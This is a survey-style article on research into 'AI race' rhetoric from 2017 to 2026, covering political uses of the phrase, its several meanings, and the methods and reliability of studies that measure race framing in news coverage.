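# Studies of AI race rhetoric, 2017–2026

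## What race language is and why researchers study it

Race language presents the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest with a leader, a laggard and something to win. Typical phrases include "AI race", "AI arms race" and "winning AI". Politicians, company executives and journalists have used such phrases often since 2017, mostly about the United States and China, and researchers in political science, law and AI ethics now study the wording itself. They count how often it appears in newspapers, read it closely in speeches and government strategies, and ask what people use it to argue for. Whether the two countries are in fact racing is a separate question, though it is hard to keep apart from questions about the wording.

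President Donald Trump gave a recent example on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. The day before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He offered this as his reason for not slowing down. The competitors are two countries, but Trump does not name the prize, and the quoted words are nearly circular unless one assumes that AI decides everything else.

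Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been more explicit about losing. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying, at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter."

Companies also use race language. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post: "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code below it linked to a letter with a five-point plan. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, recounts the episode and notes that Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022. Wang's advertisement presents the race as a war between countries, one of which was his company's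 customer.

### A short chronology

The phrase "AI arms race" was in circulation before most of this. An open letter against autonomous weapons warned of a "global AI arms race" in 2015, according to Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, an essay by two political scientists in Frankfurt. They date the wider narrative to about 2016 and find that it caught on first in American media and policy circles, then spread. Chinese investment and a remark by the Russian president gave it a push in 2017. The studies keep coming back to a handful of events:

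- 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Vladimir Putin says that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.
- 2021: The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warns that the country is not sufficiently prepared. It asks for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls, among other things.
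- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model on the day Trump returns to office.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the AI Race" in the title. It contains more than 90 federal policy actions, as Burrows notes in *Beyond the Space Race*.

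### Four things that "race" can mean

In the strict sense, an arms race is a military build-up. Diehl and Lambach, following the philosopher Peter Asaro, define it as a contest in which two or more states spur each other on, each seeking more or better armaments than the other. They think AI as a whole does not fit this definition, for two reasons. First, there was no escalating spiral. They cite the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who found in 2021 that military spending on AI was far too small for one, and they add that the main competition is over research in private technology companies, which does not follow a military logic. Second, AI is not a weapon. It can be a component of weapons, but people develop and use it mostly for civilian purposes.

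The point about spending is somewhat dated, since the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, but the point about what AI is still holds. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars broadly agree that "arms race" is the wrong name for AI competition in general, but that this competition could include an arms race in military applications. Diehl and Lambach consider lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, the best candidate. Journalists seldom make this distinction. When China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived at the White House on 24 September 2026, Ghobrial (2026), in *AI arms race takes centre stage*, used the term for a competition over something other than armaments, describing the two countries as being in an arms race towards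 "global AI dominance".

That looser usage usually refers to a contest for technological leadership. States want to be ahead in a technology with very many uses, for growth, influence and prestige as much as for defense. Such a contest has no obvious finish line, and a country that comes second loses something but can carry on. There may also be more than one contest. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this point in the slides of a 2019 talk, *AGI: Racing and cooperating*. He listed competition over national strategies, research talent, business applications and emerging markets, with leaders that differ from one area to another and change over time. He also noted that competition can drive innovation.

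Race language also describes commercial rivalry between firms. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) distinguishes the military race from a "corporate AI race", in which companies feel they must build and deploy quickly or lose their position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says the race to the most advanced AI is in practice one among mostly American companies, "run against each other". Yet those companies often describe their situation in national terms. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", a line that Abiri quotes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

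The fourth meaning is a contest to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society questions the belief that the United States and China are in a decisive race and that whoever finishes first gains a permanent strategic advantage. A race in this sense has an end point and only one winner. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter makes most sense on this reading. Diehl and Lambach, who wrote shortly before the release of ChatGPT, still placed AGI in the distant future. After that release, according to Transformer, senior people in the Biden administration became increasingly worried about AGI, and ideas spread in Washington that it was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first.

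Speakers mean different things by winning the AI race, and the meaning affects which policies they support. If winning means reaching AGI first, it seems sensible to deny China advanced chips, as the Biden administration did. David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". On that view, selling American chips abroad is a way of winning, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Supporters of both policies talk about winning the AI race, so a researcher who only counts the phrase will group opponents together.

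### The argument that the words are dangerous by themselves

Much of the case for studying race language goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), a five-page conference paper that Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, wrote in November 2017. They consider the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The dangers they name include developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a higher likelihood of conflict. The paper shared the Best Paper Award at a conference on AI, ethics and society, and later writers on the subject often cite it.

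Believing in a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because people act on what they believe about their rivals. Suppose that country A is developing AI at its own pace, but officials in country B come to believe A is racing. B hurries and drops some safety checks, which are lost even though the belief was wrong. A then sees B hurrying and has a reason to hurry too, so the mistaken belief can start a real race.

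*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this to China today. It says China is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had raised related worries in *Mainframes* (2020), warning that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety, and that arms race dynamics could hinder cooperation and make miscalculation more likely.

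The same reasoning can apply inside a laboratory. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) extends Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, adding that competitive thinking leads researchers to see ethical considerations as impediments and drop them. He thinks the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

If race rhetoric and competition over AI developed together, it is hard to say which of them caused a given shortcut on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh grant in their 2018 paper that the rhetoric also reflects real shifts in strategy, with firms competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. Hagendorff writes that in practice an AI race has long since established itself. Diehl and Lambach think the influence runs both ways, with narratives of technological conflict both coming out of international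 competition and driving it. An official who is convinced that China is close behind could also argue that gentler language would not change the danger.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe how race language could do damage, but they don't establish how much it has done. There is little direct evidence of such damage. Transformer reports one example from Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan, which opens with talk of a race for dominance, made things very hard for people in China who advocate safety guardrails. The remark fits their argument well, but it is one person's comment at one meeting.

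Still, the argument gave researchers new questions. If the words can do harm by themselves, it is worth knowing how common they are, who spreads them, and whether anyone behaves differently after hearing them. Researchers can study all of this without first settling who is ahead in AI. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, accordingly examines how writers justify the Cold War comparison and how to challenge it. The Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, traces the metaphor's origins and influence.

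Most people who study race language dislike it. Abiri's list of scholarly work on the subject includes "Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory" and "The Most Dangerous Fiction". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the second, also co-wrote the forthcoming paper on which much of the Transformer article relies. The researchers' dislike does not make their findings wrong, but it does make it important to know how they chose their texts and what rules they used to read them.

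### The researchers' vocabulary

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects of it, suggesting what the problem is and what to do about it. CSET's "competition" frame, for example, covers any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, such as "arms race" or "battle for talent". A study's corpus is the set of texts it examines. CSET's corpus consisted of more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019.

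Content analysis means sorting texts into categories by stated rules, so that researchers can count the results and others can repeat the work. CSET's researchers sorted each use of the race frame by whether it was meant to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticize the frame itself. Trump's answer in September 2026 would presumably have been hard to place, since he used the race to argue against a change.

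Other researchers read texts closely instead of counting words. Discourse analysis looks at how language builds identities, threats and justifications, usually in a small number of texts. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, takes a similar approach to the anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in American talk of an AI arms race. Narrative analysis reconstructs the setting, characters and plot that a set of texts shares. The British International Studies Association (BISA), summarizing a 2026 article, outlines an American narrative in which the United States is a leader under challenge, China is the main competitor and Europe is a like-minded but difficult partner. The plot is about winning the race, or at least not losing it. Sometimes speakers assign the roles themselves. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reports on American officials who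 cast their own country as the superhero. Close reading can identify roles and plots that a word count would miss, but it depends more on the reader, and a second reader may interpret the same texts differently.

Securitization means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Abiri recounts that in 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The House of Representatives passed a bill containing the ban that May, but the ban never became law. Researchers who find securitizing language in a debate therefore still have to find out whether the audience accepted it.

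## How researchers measure race language in text

Claims that race language is common or spreading rest on counts, and those counts depend on which texts researchers search, what they accept as race language, who labels the texts and how the labels are checked. CSET's project on AI rhetoric is a useful example because its researchers and contractors worked from one definition but used three methods, which gave quite different answers. For CSET's *Mainframes*, human coders read the articles. For *Contending Frames* a year later, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched a much larger collection for fixed phrases. Under a contract with CSET, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) then trained software to imitate the human coders, which they describe in *RheFrameDetect*.

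### Choosing the texts

Imbrie and colleagues took their articles from LexisNexis, a commercial news database. They started with 7.9 million English-language items that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020, and kept the 125,567 that mentioned AI. This corpus differs from the American press as a whole. By the source shares in one of their endnotes, about 43% of the AI items came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases. The New York Times supplied 3%. The corpus has nothing from The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post because the database did not cover them.

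The mix of sources affects the measured share of race language. Calculations from the published figures show that roughly 1% of PR Newswire's AI items contained the competition frame, compared with nearly 3% of those in The New York Times. With fewer press releases in the corpus, the share would have been higher even if news coverage had been the same. Imbrie and colleagues write that adding or removing sources would change their results, and they recommend some caution.

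The hand-coded corpus has a different weakness, its small size. By Ghosh and Loustaunau's count, coders found the competition frame in 249 of its 3,496 Reuters articles about AI, 43 of its 537 from Defense One and 1 of its 55 from Foreign Affairs. Those 293 articles span eight years, which leaves few for any single year, and it is hard to say much about Foreign Affairs from one article.

### Deciding what counts

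A phrase like "AI arms race" is easy to classify, but researchers could reasonably disagree about borderline cases. CSET's analysts first marked frames in a small set of articles. They and the contractors then wrote instructions for SPi Global, which supplied the coders, and revised the instructions over several trial rounds.

Ghosh and Loustaunau print some of the borderline examples. A sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook, DeepMind and IBM's Watson in speech-processing competitions counts as the frame because it describes a contest between several actors. A sentence about China "outpacing" other countries in 5G, the mobile network standard, also counts because outpacing implies a race. A sentence about the US-China trade war does not count because it isn't about AI. A sentence about a company "under fire" and "besieged" by an American campaign doesn't count either,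 because those words describe only what is happening to one side. The 5G decision is a little hard to reconcile with the trade war decision, unless the rest of the article was about AI.

The definition is very broad in practice. To show how their software works, Ghosh and Loustaunau chose five paragraphs in which human coders had marked the frame. One quotes a commentator who thinks Amazon is far ahead of everybody else in AI. The others describe carmakers competing for engineers in Silicon Valley, a small web developer "growing its leadership" in AI, a battle between cloud companies, and a contest in which robots had to climb out of a car. In the robot paragraph, the coders marked the word "competition". None of the five is about a race between countries, and the robot paragraph hardly frames AI development at all. A count based on these labels measures competitive language in AI coverage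 generally, so it could rise because Amazon and Microsoft were competing over products while talk about China stayed flat. Imbrie and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they suggest that future research could separate rivalry between states from private competition for talent.

### Checking whether coders agree

SPi Global's staff labelled about 19,000 documents, and two people independently labelled each document in a tenth of the set. Ghosh and Loustaunau report that the two agreed on 97% of documents. Much of that agreement could occur by chance because the race frame is rare. Across all four sources, including a large LexisNexis sample, coders found it in 942 of the 14,072 articles that discussed AI (6.7%). If two coders each flagged 6.7% of the articles at random, they would both flag the same article about 0.4% of the time (0.067 × 0.067) and both pass over it about 87% of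 the time (0.933 × 0.933), so they would agree on 87.5% of articles.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.97 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875) = 0.76

In a batch of 1,000 articles, this would mean that each coder flags 67 for race language. Both would flag the same 52, and each would flag 15 that the other doesn't, more than a fifth of that coder's total.

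Conventions differ on whether a kappa of 0.76 is good enough. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), a benchmark study, uses Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, and treats results of 0.80 or more as reliable and those from 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, follow an older scale on which anything above 0.6 is reasonably reliable. The figure of 0.76 also assumes that both coders flagged articles at the same rate and that the 97% refers only to articles about AI. If it refers to all 19,000 documents, about 4,900 of which were not about AI, chance agreement is higher and kappa drops to about 0.68.

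Ghosh and Loustaunau report 87% agreement for paragraphs but don't define it, so the figure is weak evidence that the coding was reliable. Coders labelled paragraphs only in articles where they had found the frame, and flagged 1,503 of 21,262, or about 7%. Two coders who each flagged 7% of paragraphs at random would also agree about 87% of the time. If the figure is plain agreement over all paragraphs, kappa is around 0.01, and the coders agreed on where the frame was no better than chance. That is probably not what happened, because software trained on the paragraph labels later reproduced them fairly well on paragraphs it had not been trained on, which would be difficult if the labels were mostly noise. Perhaps the 87% is the share of flagged paragraphs on which both coders agreed, which would be a good result.

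When a label is rare, coders often agree on most texts but still have a low alpha. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four studies in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but alpha was below 0.45.

### Searching for fixed phrases

Imbrie and colleagues used a dictionary method because reading 125,567 articles would have been expensive. They recorded the competition frame wherever a mention of AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "Sputnik", "foreign adversary", "arms race", "battle", "competition", "conflict", "rivalry", "superiority" or "strategic advantage". They also built dictionaries for three other frames: killer robots, a world without work, and AI as an economic gold rush.

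Twenty characters is three or four words, so the rule picks up "AI arms race" and "battle for AI talent" but misses "the rivalry between China and the United States over AI", where 42 characters separate the two terms. None of the terms listed above would match Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", though they are only examples from a longer list. The rule can also pick up text that is not race language, such as an announcement of an AI competition for high school students. Imbrie and colleagues did look at some of the hits, since they left "terminator" out of the killer robots dictionary because it produced too many false positives. However, they give no figure for precision.

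The dictionary found at least one of the four frames in only 3,207 of the AI articles, or 2.6%. To see whether that was too low, the researchers sampled 250 articles and found "only six" (2.4%) that the dictionary had wrongly passed over. But the frames are so rare that 2.4% of the remaining articles is almost as many as the dictionary found.

If the sample came from the 122,360 articles without a recorded frame, about 2,900 of them contained a frame that the dictionary missed (0.024 × 122,360), compared with 3,207 articles in which it detected one. Recall, the share of true cases that a method finds, would then be about 3,207 / (3,207 + 2,900), or 52%. The endnote doesn't make clear whether the sample came from these articles or from all 125,567, but the second reading changes recall by less than a percentage point.

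The estimate is rough because it rests on only six cases. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.9% to 5.2%, so the dictionary missed between about 1,100 and 6,300 articles, and its recall was between 34% and 75%. These recall figures assume that all 3,207 hits were correct. If a fifth were false alarms, recall would be about 47%. The estimate also covers the four frames together, so recall for the competition frame alone could be higher or lower.

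A method that finds only half of the cases can still show a trend correctly if it finds the same share every year. Changes in vocabulary can distort the trend. If journalists moved from "arms race" to "winning", and the dictionary included only the first term, it would show a decline in race language that never happened. Six missed articles are too few to check for this problem year by year.

### Why the human count was almost five times higher

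Human coders flagged the competition frame in 649 of 9,984 articles about AI (6.5%), while the dictionary flagged it in 1,702 of 125,567 (1.4%). Both samples came from LexisNexis, and both sets of researchers used the same definition of the frame.

The difference in years covered does not explain the gap. The hand-coded sample ends in 2019 and the dictionary's corpus ends in 2020. Imbrie and colleagues recorded 728 competition frames in 2020 and put them at 1.3% of that year's AI articles, which implies about 56,000 articles. Without 2020, the dictionary's share is still 1.4%.

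Missed phrases explain part of the difference. With a recall of 52%, the competition frame's true share of the dictionary's larger corpus would be about 2.6%, and even with a recall of 34% it would be only 4%. If the true share were 6.5%, the 250 audited articles without a recorded frame should have included about 13 in which the dictionary had missed that frame. The auditors found six with any of the four frames.

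The rest probably comes from the mix of sources and the breadth of the label. By the dictionary's count, the share at The New York Times was about 2.8%, double the average. If the hand-coded sample contained fewer press releases and more journalism, that difference and the missed phrases could together bring the dictionary's figure above 5%. SPi Global's coders, who accepted robot contests and a small company's "leadership", were probably also more generous than the CSET researchers who decided what counted as a miss in the audit. How much each of these contributed can't be determined from the published figures. Estimates of how common race language was in AI coverage therefore ranged from one article in 70 to one in 15, depending on the method and the sample.

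The 2020 figures also show why it matters whether researchers report a count or a share. That year accounts for 43% of all the competition frames in the nine-year period and about 45% of all articles about AI, so the count rose sharply while the share barely changed. The count is the better guide to how often people came across race language, and the share is the better guide to how journalists tended to present AI when they wrote about it. The two measures also diverged in CSET's first study, where the number of articles with the frame rose while their share fell after 2015.

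An article-level count gives a passing mention the same weight as a whole essay on the subject. In the articles that human coders flagged, the race frame appeared in only about 1.6 of 23 paragraphs.

### Training software on human labels

Ghosh and Loustaunau wanted a system that could label news almost as it appeared. They converted each article into a list of numbers that represents its content, then trained several standard classifiers to detect the frame. Articles without the frame outnumbered those with it 14 to 1, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 93% of the time and find nothing. Overall accuracy is therefore not useful here. For the articles that contain the frame, they report precision (the share of flagged articles that are correct), recall (the share of articles with the frame that are flagged), and F1 (an average of the two that is low if either one is low).

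No article-level classifier scored well on F1. The table shows four of them. Its last column gives the share of AI articles that each classifier flags, calculated as the true share times recall, divided by precision. The calculation uses the coders' figure of 6.7% as the true share.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of AI articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.27 | about 26% |
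| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.33 | about 3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | about 3% |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |

The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.33. The logistic regression found two thirds of the relevant articles, but five out of six articles it flagged were not relevant. An estimate of how common race language is would have been almost nine times higher with the logistic regression than with the perceptron, using the same articles and human labels.

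Classifying paragraphs worked much better. Coders had also highlighted the exact words that expressed the frame, and Ghosh and Loustaunau trained a neural network to give those words more weight. It reached a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.81. Presumably it is easier to spot two competitive words in a paragraph than in a long article about something else. But this network only had to search articles that people had already identified as containing the frame, and the reported scores are for the two stages separately. In the full system, the second stage would search only the articles that passed the first. If the perceptron did the first stage, roughly three quarters of the relevant articles would be lost, and the full system would find only about a fifth of the relevant paragraphs.

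### Language models as coders

Researchers now often use large language models to label text. They can describe the category in ordinary sentences instead of supplying thousands of labelled training examples. A language model can also take the surrounding text into account, so it may be able to distinguish "this is an arms race" from "this is not an arms race". The method is cheap enough to use on very large collections, including one of about 100,000 American and Chinese documents on AI. However, the labels may be wrong, and most careful tests of their accuracy concern other subjects.

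Kunjar and colleagues' study of how American news sites covered the 2022 mpox epidemic is probably the closest to CSET's task. Two of the researchers developed seven frames and labelled 100 articles by hand. Their kappa was 0.57 after the first round and 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements and labelled again. Measured against one coder's final labels, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.63, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 0.52 and a small Llama model 0.46. A simple word-counting classifier agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.28.

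Scores varied widely between frames. Claude scored 0.95 on a frame about racial disparities and the disease's name, which tends to come with distinctive words. Of the seven frames, the closest to AI race language was "global relations", which covered arguments for cooperating with other countries or putting one's own first. Both humans and models found it hard to identify. The humans began at 0.39 and ended at 0.71, Claude reached 0.51, and the open models reached about 0.25. Only ten of the 100 articles contained this frame, so its scores are imprecise.

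*What Does the Model See?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for news videos. Two trained people labelling whether a video was about conflict reached an alpha of 0.84, while the best automated method reached 0.76. Six models agreed with one another at only 0.63. When the researchers ran the same model twice on the same videos, between 97% and nearly 100% of its labels were identical. Rerunning a model therefore catches few of its mistakes, because it mostly repeats them.

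Mistakes of this kind often lean one way, so they don't cancel out. Sobhy (2026), in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, had three language models label French news headlines by majority vote, then asked two outside people to label 499 of them without seeing the models' answers. For threat framing, the models' recall was 0.86 and their precision 0.42. By the same arithmetic as in the table, they flagged about twice as many threatening headlines as the humans did. A majority vote does not fix this if the models share this tendency, and Sobhy notes that they learned from overlapping data. A study with the same bias would report about twice as much race language as human coders would find.

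A comparison, say between American and Chinese newspapers, can still be valid if the bias is the same on both sides. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often using a model to label text changes a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, and used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 social science hypotheses. Even with the strongest models, the conclusion differed from the one based on human labels about 31% of the time. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 5% for detecting humor, but over 65% for some models on tasks that included classifying frames, which is the type of task relevant here.

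Part of the problem is that researchers choose the model and the prompt. By selecting a model and one of a handful of rephrased prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of hypotheses where no real effect existed, and could reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences. A researcher who wanted to show that race language had surged after DeepSeek could very likely find a model and prompt that showed it, and readers of the published paper could not tell that the setup had been chosen for its result.

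The prompt's effect on average is less clear. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) got better results from a small Llama model by making it follow a fixed series of steps. Kunjar and colleagues tried several similar refinements and thought the gains too small to justify the effort. Baumann's team found that differences between prompts accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. This is compatible with the finding about manipulation, because a change of wording can still alter a borderline result, even though no wording may be much better than the others in general.

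Most of the models in these tests are from 2024 and 2025. Current models are considerably stronger and would probably do better, though perhaps by less than one might hope, since the nature of the task explained more of the risk in the analysis by Baumann and colleagues than the model's accuracy did. Human labelling helped most against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But such small samples miss many real effects. A study of race language that relies on a model should therefore at least report how the model performed against human labels on the study's own texts. Many studies don't, and of 85 methodological papers that recommended language models for this kind of work, 48 did not address validation.

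It also helps if people label the text before they see the model's labels. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues had participants choose a frame, then showed them the model's explanations. Participants rated the explanations 4.1 out of 5 for how sensible they were, even though the model had sometimes chosen a different frame, and some reconsidered their own choice. That influence may be useful to a researcher looking for new interpretations, but it would spoil an independent check.

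### What close reading can catch

To illustrate the competition frame, Imbrie and colleagues quote a CBS News report that US-China tensions were "stoking the narrative of an all-out artificial intelligence arms race". The dictionary counts this sentence because "artificial intelligence" appears next to "arms race". But the journalist calls the arms race a narrative and does not say that it exists. A reader would need the rest of the report to tell whether it questions that narrative or goes along with it.

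Counting race phrases can mislead when texts criticize the idea of a race. The notes to CSET's *Mainframes* list Heather Roff's "The Frame Problem: The AI 'Arms Race' Isn't One" and Tim Hwang and Alex Pascal's "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race". A phrase search would record both as race language, so if such criticism became more common, the count would rise even as the idea lost support. The human coders for *Mainframes* could account for this because they had a separate category for criticism of the frame. The dictionary study dropped the distinction when it moved to a larger corpus, and Ghosh and Loustaunau left it for future work.

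Whether a study should count quoted race language depends on what it measures. If a newspaper reports that Trump wants to win the AI race, a study of what the public reads should count the phrase, but a study of what journalists believe should not. Sobhy warns that quotation and irony are often impossible to recognize from a headline alone, so researchers need the full article to separate a newspaper's own voice from that of the people it quotes. Recognizing irony may take more than the article. A columnist who writes "good news, we are winning the AI race" above a story about electricity bills is mocking the phrase, but a reader has to know the columnist, or at least read to the end, to be sure.

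Close reading can also pick up race language that lacks the usual words. A search for CSET's printed terms would miss Bessent's warning about China pulling away on AI, though it described a race and its stakes. The opposite mistake is to treat a topic as a frame. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues note that critics say automated frame analysis often does this. An article about chip export controls has the same topic whether it presents them as a move in a race or as a trade dispute.

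Readers can also find race language that isn't in the text. Kunjar and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier methodologists about "coder frames", which come from the researcher's own expectations. Someone who has spent years arguing that the AI race is a dangerous fiction may find race language where others would not.

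## Race language in newspapers

In August 2017 Wired ran the headline "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race", and The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg ran similar ones in 2018. CSET's *Mainframes* opens with these headlines and asks how accurately they represented elite opinion. In the AI coverage it examined, the number of articles using race language grew from 2012 onward, but their share peaked in 2015, before the headlines appeared. *Contending Frames*, by Imbrie and colleagues, searched the much larger LexisNexis collection and also found a peak in 2015.

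That is earlier than the usual history of the subject suggests. China's national plan and Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world both came in 2017, and Diehl and Lambach date the wider narrative to about 2016.

### The peak in 2015

Part of the peak may have come from people who were trying to prevent an arms race. Imbrie and colleagues also tracked a "killer robots" frame, which covers warnings about weapons that choose their own targets. Its share peaked in 2015 too, when it was almost as common as the competition frame, and they connect this to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which was very active that year. The open letter that warned of a "global AI arms race" also dates from 2015. An article quoting that phrase would count towards the competition frame, even though the signatories wanted to prevent such a race. It is unclear how much of the peak this explains.

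The 2015 peak may also be partly due to the small number of AI articles at the time. Reviewing earlier research in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) note that reporting on AI began to rise steeply between 2014 and 2016. In one study they cite, about 40% of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 fell in 2018. There were therefore far fewer AI articles in 2015 than later, so a modest number of race articles could change the share a lot. In a year with 300 AI articles, for example, ten more or fewer race articles would change it by over three percentage points. Still, two searches with different methods and a very different mix of outlets found the same peak year, which makes pure chance less likely.

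CSET's researchers saw the later decline as good news, writing that reporting on AI had become more sophisticated and diverse. It probably had become more diverse, but it is harder to say whether it had become more sophisticated, because the share of race language also falls when newspapers and press offices publish more AI material of any kind. Imbrie and colleagues sampled 250 articles to check for missed frames and found many that advertised a product or mentioned AI only in passing. More articles like these would lower the share even if coverage of the race had not become more sophisticated.

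Most uses of the race frame that *Mainframes* examined were explanations of how the world is, as when a reporter describes two countries as rivals. An increasing share were calls for change or criticisms of the frame itself. Both were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion and analysis alongside news, than in Reuters. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to call for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they were most often connected with the French and Russian governments. China's government, the rival in most American versions of the story, was not among the most frequent sources of these calls, perhaps because English-language outlets seldom report Chinese officials' arguments at length.

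Race language therefore seems to have become more argumentative as its share fell. But these categories divide a small set of articles, and criticism grew, so some of the later uses came from people who rejected the idea of a race.

### More race language, but no larger a share

By number of uses alone, race language surged in 2020. Imbrie and colleagues recorded 728 uses that year, six times the yearly average for 2012 to 2019.

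Coverage of AI grew by slightly more than that, from an average of 8,700 articles a year to about 56,000 in 2020, a figure inferred from the published share of 1.3%. Race language rose roughly in line with coverage.

The same comparison can be made for the other frames. Besides killer robots, these were "economic gold rush", in which AI creates enormous wealth, and "world without work", in which it replaces human labor.

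| Frame | Uses, 2012–2019 | Share of AI articles | Uses, 2020 | Share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 974 | 1.4% | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 333 | 0.5% | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 387 | 0.6% | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 384 | 0.6% | 96 | 0.2% |

The competition frame was a little less common in 2020 than in earlier years, and rounding alone doesn't explain the gap between 1.4% and 1.3%. The published 1.3% could stand for anything from 1.25% to 1.35%, so the number of AI articles in 2020 could be anywhere from 53,900 to 58,200. The researchers reported the 301 uses of the "world without work" frame as 0.5%, which rules out any total below 54,700. Within the remaining range, the competition frame's share was between 1.25% and 1.33% in 2020, compared with between 1.37% and 1.45% over the earlier years.

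Imbrie and colleagues also write that the competition frame's share increased between 2012 and 2020. This is compatible with a peak in 2015, since the share can fall after that and still end above its 2012 level. But their statement alone would mislead a reader about the later years.

The sixfold growth in coverage may partly reflect changes in what LexisNexis held, which the researchers did not adjust for. Some outlets appear in the data only in 2020. The researchers report that their main conclusions don't depend on including those outlets, but the American press as a whole may still have expanded its AI coverage less than sixfold.

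### Did general newspapers converge on the race?

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie and colleagues write that outlets for foreign policy specialists, such as Defense One and Foreign Affairs, had become more diverse in how they discussed AI, while outlets for general readers "appear to have converged" on competition. They worry that such convergence could undermine cooperation on standards, testing and safety. They also suggest that attitudes among specialists hardened between 2012 and 2015, and that this may have encouraged a wider public to see AI as a contest. This last claim would matter a great deal if it were true, because it would help explain how experts' language reaches everyone else.

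The evidence about specialists is weak because most of it comes from Reuters, a general news agency. Reuters supplied roughly 85% of the articles with the frame in *Mainframes*, according to Ghosh and Loustaunau's published counts. Foreign Affairs supplied only one, which is too few to show how the language of its writers changed over the years. Defense One used the frame at a rate of 8%, compared with 7% for Reuters. A peak in these data mainly reflects what Reuters was publishing in 2015.

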